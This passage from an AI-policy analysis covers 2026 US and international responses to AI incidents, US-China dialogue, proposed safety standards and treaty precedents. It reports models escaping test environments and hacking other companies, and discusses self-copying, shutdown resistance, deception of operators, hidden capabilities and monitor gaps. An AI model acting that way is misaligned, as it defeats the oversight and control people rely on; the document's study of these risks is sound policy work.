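Access might be a good predictor. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though he didn't directly oversee AI testing. In August, officials briefed a few companies on the framework for voluntary reviews and said they wouldn't publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that other companies worried they didn't know enough about the framework to take part.

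Lobbying can also be one way that strategic position affects policy. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Businesses worried less about AI's dangers than campaign groups, unions and researchers did, and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. If a country with more AI companies gets more pressure for lax rules, a government that gives in to lobbyists will look much like one that is protecting the national interest. However, the data are from before ChatGPT and don't show whether companies got the rules they asked for.

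### What incidents changed

Congress responded to incidents faster than the president did. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrict a risky model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, backed a kill switch in October.

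A bill's timing can give the wrong impression of its origin. Obernolte introduced FRONTIER on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, but FRONTIER grew out of the June draft, so the hack can't have been its origin. The link to the hack is clearer for MONITOR and SAFE. Senator Adam Schiff cited "rogue collusive AI agents" in his September piece *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), before he introduced MONITOR. Jacobs justified SAFE by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

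So far these incidents have produced many bills but no law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that week that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

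The executive branch acted faster when it saw a specific danger, as it did in June when it restricted Anthropic's models. According to the legal research group LawAI, the danger apparently caught the government by surprise, and officials improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI. The restriction looks more like a reaction to events than a plan to protect a lead.

Still, governments don't all respond to an incident in the same way. Trump made his "hoax" remark about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in the same month the attack was disclosed, and Britain hardened its tone only in the autumn. How much danger a government sees in an incident seems to depend partly on who is in charge.

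### When new information changes a country's interests

Defenders of the interest explanation can answer much of this. A country's interests depend on both what it would gain and what it would lose by accepting a limit. If a new model can break into American hospitals and banks, the United States has more to gain from testing models before release, even if its lead over China hasn't changed. On this view, Mythos changed American interests, and American policy changed as a result.

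Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and a certain limit on AI would cost $100 billion. The limit is worth having if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than 1 percentage point. A government that expects a reduction of half a point should refuse the limit, but it should accept the limit if it later comes to expect a reduction of 2 points. So a change of belief can reverse a government's policy even when both costs stay the same.

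This reply is reasonable if the change in belief can be established without looking at the policy. A public event or test result has to come before the decision, it has to count for every government that knew about it, and it should predict the direction of the change. The May 2026 review meets these conditions fairly well, because Mythos came first and its abilities were public knowledge.

The reply that policy follows a government's beliefs about AI's danger cannot be refuted if those beliefs are inferred from the policy itself. Anyone can say that Biden required reports because he thought the danger was high and that Trump scrapped them because he thought it was low, and the same reasoning would fit any other policy. The reply also concedes the main point. No discovery in January 2025 had made AI less dangerous, so two presidents of the same country reached different conclusions from the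 same evidence, and the change in policy is explained by the difference between them.

Trump's shift in autumn 2026 falls somewhere in between. He had new reasons to worry, because companies had disclosed more misbehaviour by their models and cyberattacks were increasing. But his party was also facing midterm elections, which it lost, and he may have been responding more to voters' concerns than to engineers'. The Force's papers on the auditor deadline might show which mattered more.

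A weaker version of the interest explanation would be consistent with most of these reversals. In this version, strategic position limits how far a government will go, while elections, lobbyists and incidents determine what it does within those limits. Biden's reporting rules and Trump's voluntary reviews would both fall within the American limits, as would the two presidents' different chip controls. The limits must be specified in advance, or this version could fit any outcome. Strict caps on how fast American models improve, with nothing comparable in China, would fall outside the American limits. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the SAFE AI Act may test whether those limits hold, although it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

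## Which international standards governments could agree on

If strategic position limits how far a government will go, some standards should be acceptable to every government and others to none. As a simple rule, a government accepts a standard when the risk the standard removes, plus any side benefit, outweighs what the government gives up through restraint. A side benefit is anything else the government gains by agreeing, such as chips, money or information about a rival.

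A country that follows an agreed standard while its rival cheats gets less safety than if both had complied, and it also falls behind. Each government therefore has to guess how likely the other is to comply.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are considering a rule requiring independent testers to examine every frontier model before its release. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

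| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk removed if the other side complies** | 40 | 45 |
| **Cost if the other side complies** | 30 | 35 |
| **Risk removed if the other side cheats** | 10 | 10 |
| **Cost if the other side cheats** | 50 | 45 |

If the United States and China both comply, each gains 10. But if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to comply, the United States expects 0.6 × (40 − 30) + 0.4 × (10 − 50) = −10, and China expects 0.6 × (45 − 35) + 0.4 × (10 − 45) = −8. Because each expects a loss, both refuse the deal, even though both would have gained if they had complied.

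Now suppose inspections raise each side's confidence to 90 percent. The American figure becomes +5 and the Chinese figure +5.5, so both accept. They would still accept if the inspectors learned secrets worth 3 to each side.

A side benefit can also turn a refusal into acceptance, but it may leave the side that grants it worse off. If confidence stays at 60 percent and the United States relaxes chip controls in a way that is worth 12 to China, China's payoff rises from −8 to +4. But if relaxing the controls is worth −6 to the United States, the American payoff falls from −10 to −16, and Washington would need something worth more than 16 in return. Verification is more promising because it can help both sides.

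### Nine proposals

The table lists the standards roughly from least to most demanding. The positions are judgements based on what each government has signed, enacted or proposed.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | Middle powers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared incident definitions** | Likely | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | US-China incident channel; reporting duties in the AI Act; Call for Control |
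| **Emergency channels** | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes | US-China agreement of September 2026; Paris declaration |
| **Common test methods** | Likely for misuse | Possible, outside US-led groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | US plan to exchange testing practice with China; network of testing institutes |
| **Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biological Weapons Convention |
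| **Protection of model weights** | Yes | Likely against criminals | Yes | Yes | Divided over open models | San Francisco Declaration; AI Act; China's draft export controls |
| **Independent testing before release** | Voluntary only | By its own regulators | Yes | Voluntary for now | Many | US executive order of June 2026; EU code of practice; Call for Control |
| **Tests for loss of control** | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | Many | EU code; China's safety framework; British institute's work |
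| **Licensing** | Not now | At home only | Unlikely soon | Not now | A few | June order rules out a mandatory licence; Chinese assessments of public services |
| **Limits on training** | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Few | No such proposal from Washington or Beijing; British refusal to ban superintelligence |

Governments would give up little by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, but they still have to choose one. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server during a test and staff delete the copy before it does any harm. This would count as an incident only if the definition were based on behaviour rather than damage. A behaviour-based definition is much more useful for alignment, because a near miss may be the only warning anyone gets. Reporting near misses would also tell a rival a little about what the model can do, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already published accounts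 of escapes by their own models, so the added disadvantage is probably small.

It isn't clear who would maintain these definitions as models change. The AI summits still depend on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends a more durable secretariat, and technical meetings alongside the large public ones. This arrangement would suit definitions and test methods, which need revising more often than leaders need to meet.

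A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons looks easy to agree on because governments have already accepted most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, including AI. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. Governments would mostly still have to agree to make developers check whether their models could help an amateur make a pathogen, and block that help. This would burden Chinese developers and France's Mistral AI more than OpenAI, because they rely more on open-weight models, and anyone can strip the safeguards from those. A serious ban might require developers to withhold the weights of any model that could give such help.

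Protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft helps the leading country most. The follower gives up the chance to benefit from stolen models, so Beijing would probably prefer a standard aimed at criminals to one that accused states of spying. The same security measures would stop both criminals and state spies, so the standard could mention criminals without mentioning states. It would also have to exempt developers that publish their weights.

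Governments disagree about who should test AI models before release and whether developers can refuse. The US government accepts such testing as long as companies consent. Governments might therefore be able to agree on an international rule that each country must test its own models with its own staff. This rule would be weaker than the one in the worked example because each government would have to trust other governments' testers.

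Licensing is harder to agree on because it lets officials block a model's release. The MONITOR bill in Congress would require approval before release, so the American position could change, though accepting an international licence would be a much bigger step than adopting a domestic one. A cap on training would be even harder to agree on because it would erase the American lead and bring foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

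### What rivals can safely share

The United States and China tell their own citizens about many of the same AI dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents in their original languages. It leaves out international declarations to examine what each side tells its domestic audience. Two of the researchers independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion.

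A comparison of the documents found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. One of the strongest overlaps was the concern that users get too little information about an AI system. The documents also shared concerns about reliability.

The team collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material. About twice as many of the documents were Chinese as American. A shared worry also shows only that both governments would value a reduction in the risk, not what they would give up to get it. For example, Washington and Beijing may agree completely that models should be reliable and still refuse to let each other's engineers check them.

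Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines that included models copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. The researchers had no lead in frontier AI to protect, so they gave up less by agreeing than a government would.

Some safety research is safer to share than the rest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They judged that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable topics. For example, governments can share a protocol for shutting down a runaway model without revealing how to train a better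 one.

Alignment tests are harder to share because a good one often has to look inside the model. There are several ways this can give away secrets:

- A tester who suspects deception will want to compare a model's answers with its private reasoning. That reasoning is also excellent material for distillation.
- Tests that examine a model's internal activity need access to its weights, or to software that runs on them.
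- A model may hide what it can do, so testers retrain or prompt it to bring out its full ability. Their methods would help a rival get more out of its own models.
- Testing a monitor shows which kinds of misbehaviour it misses, and a hostile user could exploit the gaps.

Biological tests have a similar problem, since a detailed set of questions and answers about making a pathogen is itself dangerous.

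American and Chinese testers could each run the same loss-of-control test on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and compare results. If one team found that the model resisted shutdown in 12 percent of runs and the other found 3 percent, they would know that their methods differed. Once their figures agreed, each country could use the test on its own closed models and share only the result. Both would then know what a result meant, though each would still have to trust the other to report it truthfully.

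### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have started with the least demanding standards. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they discussed a protocol for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

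Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, said the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn something too, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The proposal did not include chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

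Trump and Xi met at the White House that week. Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese statement uses AI and says "in" November.

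Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government has explained how humans would stay involved in military decisions, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out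 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Another meeting is expected at the G20 in Miami in December.

All of this fits the acceptance rule. A channel requires almost nothing of either country and could prevent a disaster. If an American model escaped during testing and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might, without a warning, mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. But fear could explain the channel just as well as interests do, since Bessent proposed it two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. The dialogue itself can't have been a response to that disclosure, because the two countries had agreed to it in May.

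The United States and China need to agree on what counts as an incident before anyone can judge whether the channel works. If China sends no alerts for a year, Washington won't know whether nothing happened or whether something happened that Beijing didn't count as an incident. Both governments also need to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before they need to. Monthly test messages about minor incidents would be a good start.

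### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Any international standard will depend on developers, and their record on an earlier promise is mixed. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to set out what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below that level. If a company couldn't do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

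Publishing a framework is the easiest commitment to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. The other eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, were not on its list. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. The company said it was keeping them, and the promises were vague enough for both sides to make a case.

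A bigger weakness of the promise not to deploy a dangerous model is that each company sets its own threshold and can change it. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The companies are in the same situation as the countries in the worked example.

Two recent developments make the record harder to interpret. First, California's law now requires similar plans from large developers, and the EU's code asks for something close to them. A company that publishes a framework today may be obeying a law or preparing for an inspection, so its behaviour no longer shows much about whether voluntary promises work. Second, the escapes of 2026 happened at two companies that had published frameworks. Those companies did disclose the escapes, and the public would probably have learned less from companies that had promised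 nothing.

### Access and markets in return for restraint

Chips are the most obvious thing the US could offer China in return for restraint. The US government asked for a share of the revenue in return for allowing Nvidia's H200 sales to China, but it could have asked for evidence that the buyers' models had passed a safety test. Bessent's alert proposal also left out chip controls, which made it easier to agree on but gave the US less to offer in exchange for a stricter agreement.

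Rented chips would be a better reward than sold ones, because a seller can't easily take back a chip that has reached China, whereas a data centre operator can cut off a customer in minutes. The threat of losing access would make cheating less attractive. But the American rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of access. Unless the US government grants licences in return for safety measures, it has given up its most flexible incentive.

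For middle powers, early access to new models could play the same role. A government that got a model 30 days before release could use it to fix weaknesses in its hospitals and banks, and in return it might guard the model closely and adopt common tests. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models shows the risk of such deals. A country that relies on American access for its defences needs some assurance that the US government won't suddenly withdraw it.

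Governments of countries where an AI product is sold can impose conditions too, but the first to act risks having the developer withdraw the product. A participation threshold would reduce that risk. Governments would sign a common testing rule that would take effect only once enough large markets had joined that a developer couldn't afford to leave them all. The Montreal Protocol similarly required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals before it could take effect.

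### Checking an agreement and leaving it

Training runs are easier to check than alignment, since they use large numbers of chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could later examine a random sample. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those chips, without having to see every model the company was building.

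This works only for chips the inspectors know about, so they would also need sales records, satellite pictures and intelligence to find hidden data centres. The snapshots also would not show that a permitted model was safe, because a government could keep to a cap on training and still build a model that deceived its operators.

Governments need a way to loosen even a well-verified cap. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a cap, and asks when they should raise it. He wants a condition that tracks the real danger, leaves governments some sovereignty, is easy to verify and has worked in earlier treaties, in that order of importance. The first and third criteria conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but it is a matter of opinion whether researchers have solved alignment, and companies with billions at stake would lobby the experts who decide.

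He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development could safely continue, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Developers who expect the cap to end can stockpile chips and data in advance. But a fixed period also makes signing easier, because a government that doubts the danger can treat the agreement as a trial.

His ranking seems wrong for rivals, though. In the worked example, the United States accepts the agreement only if it thinks China is more than 80 percent likely to comply. Without that confidence, there is no agreement to relax, even if the proposed conditions track the danger accurately. Verification should probably come first when the two main parties distrust each other this much.

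Exit clauses raise a similar problem. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so other countries would have time to respond if one left. But a country that already has the chips doesn't have to build anything. Under a cap on training, developers would still use large data centres to serve their customers, and they could switch many of those chips to training within days. Notice would give much better protection if inspectors stayed until the notice period ended.

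### Lessons from ozone and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent, since the United States led the world in producing ozone-destroying chemicals and still accepted cuts. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. Under the acceptance rule, the United States would clearly accept the protocol, even if the estimates had been much less favorable.

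The treaty also changed the costs and benefits of joining for other countries. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and later set up a fund to help them pay. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international controls before the treaty was signed and could expect to sell the replacements.

AI has few large producers, as ozone-destroying chemicals did, but nobody can estimate the benefits of an AI limit as the agency did for ozone. Refrigerators still kept food cold with new coolants, whereas no substitute for a more capable AI model offers the same advantage without the same danger. Giving up ozone-destroying chemicals also didn't weaken a country's military, as giving up more capable models could.

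The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covered a technology that did matter in war. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept their nuclear weapons and promised not to give them to anyone else. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a vague pledge that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Some also got protection. South Korea, which the United States was defending, joined in 1975 and gave up a secret weapons programme under American pressure.

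The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can cooperate to restrict third countries, and that those countries will accept inspections if they get enough in return. It is weaker evidence that leading states will accept inspections themselves, because it didn't require the nuclear powers to open their weapons sites. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's missiles only in 1987, in a separate treaty. China, which had fewer weapons than either, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

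Its exit clause has also caused trouble. A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The UN doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, Finke notes, but North Korea hasn't given up any weapons as a result.

An AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would appeal to Washington, which already prefers limits on transfer to limits on building. It would be harder to enforce than the original, since a stolen model fits on a few disks while a bomb programme needs uranium and large factories. Middle powers can also download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, so they would need a better offer than access to civilian AI. The worst problem is that the treaty would leave frontier developers free to train the models most likely to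 escape human control, just as the original left the most dangerous technology with the countries that already had it.
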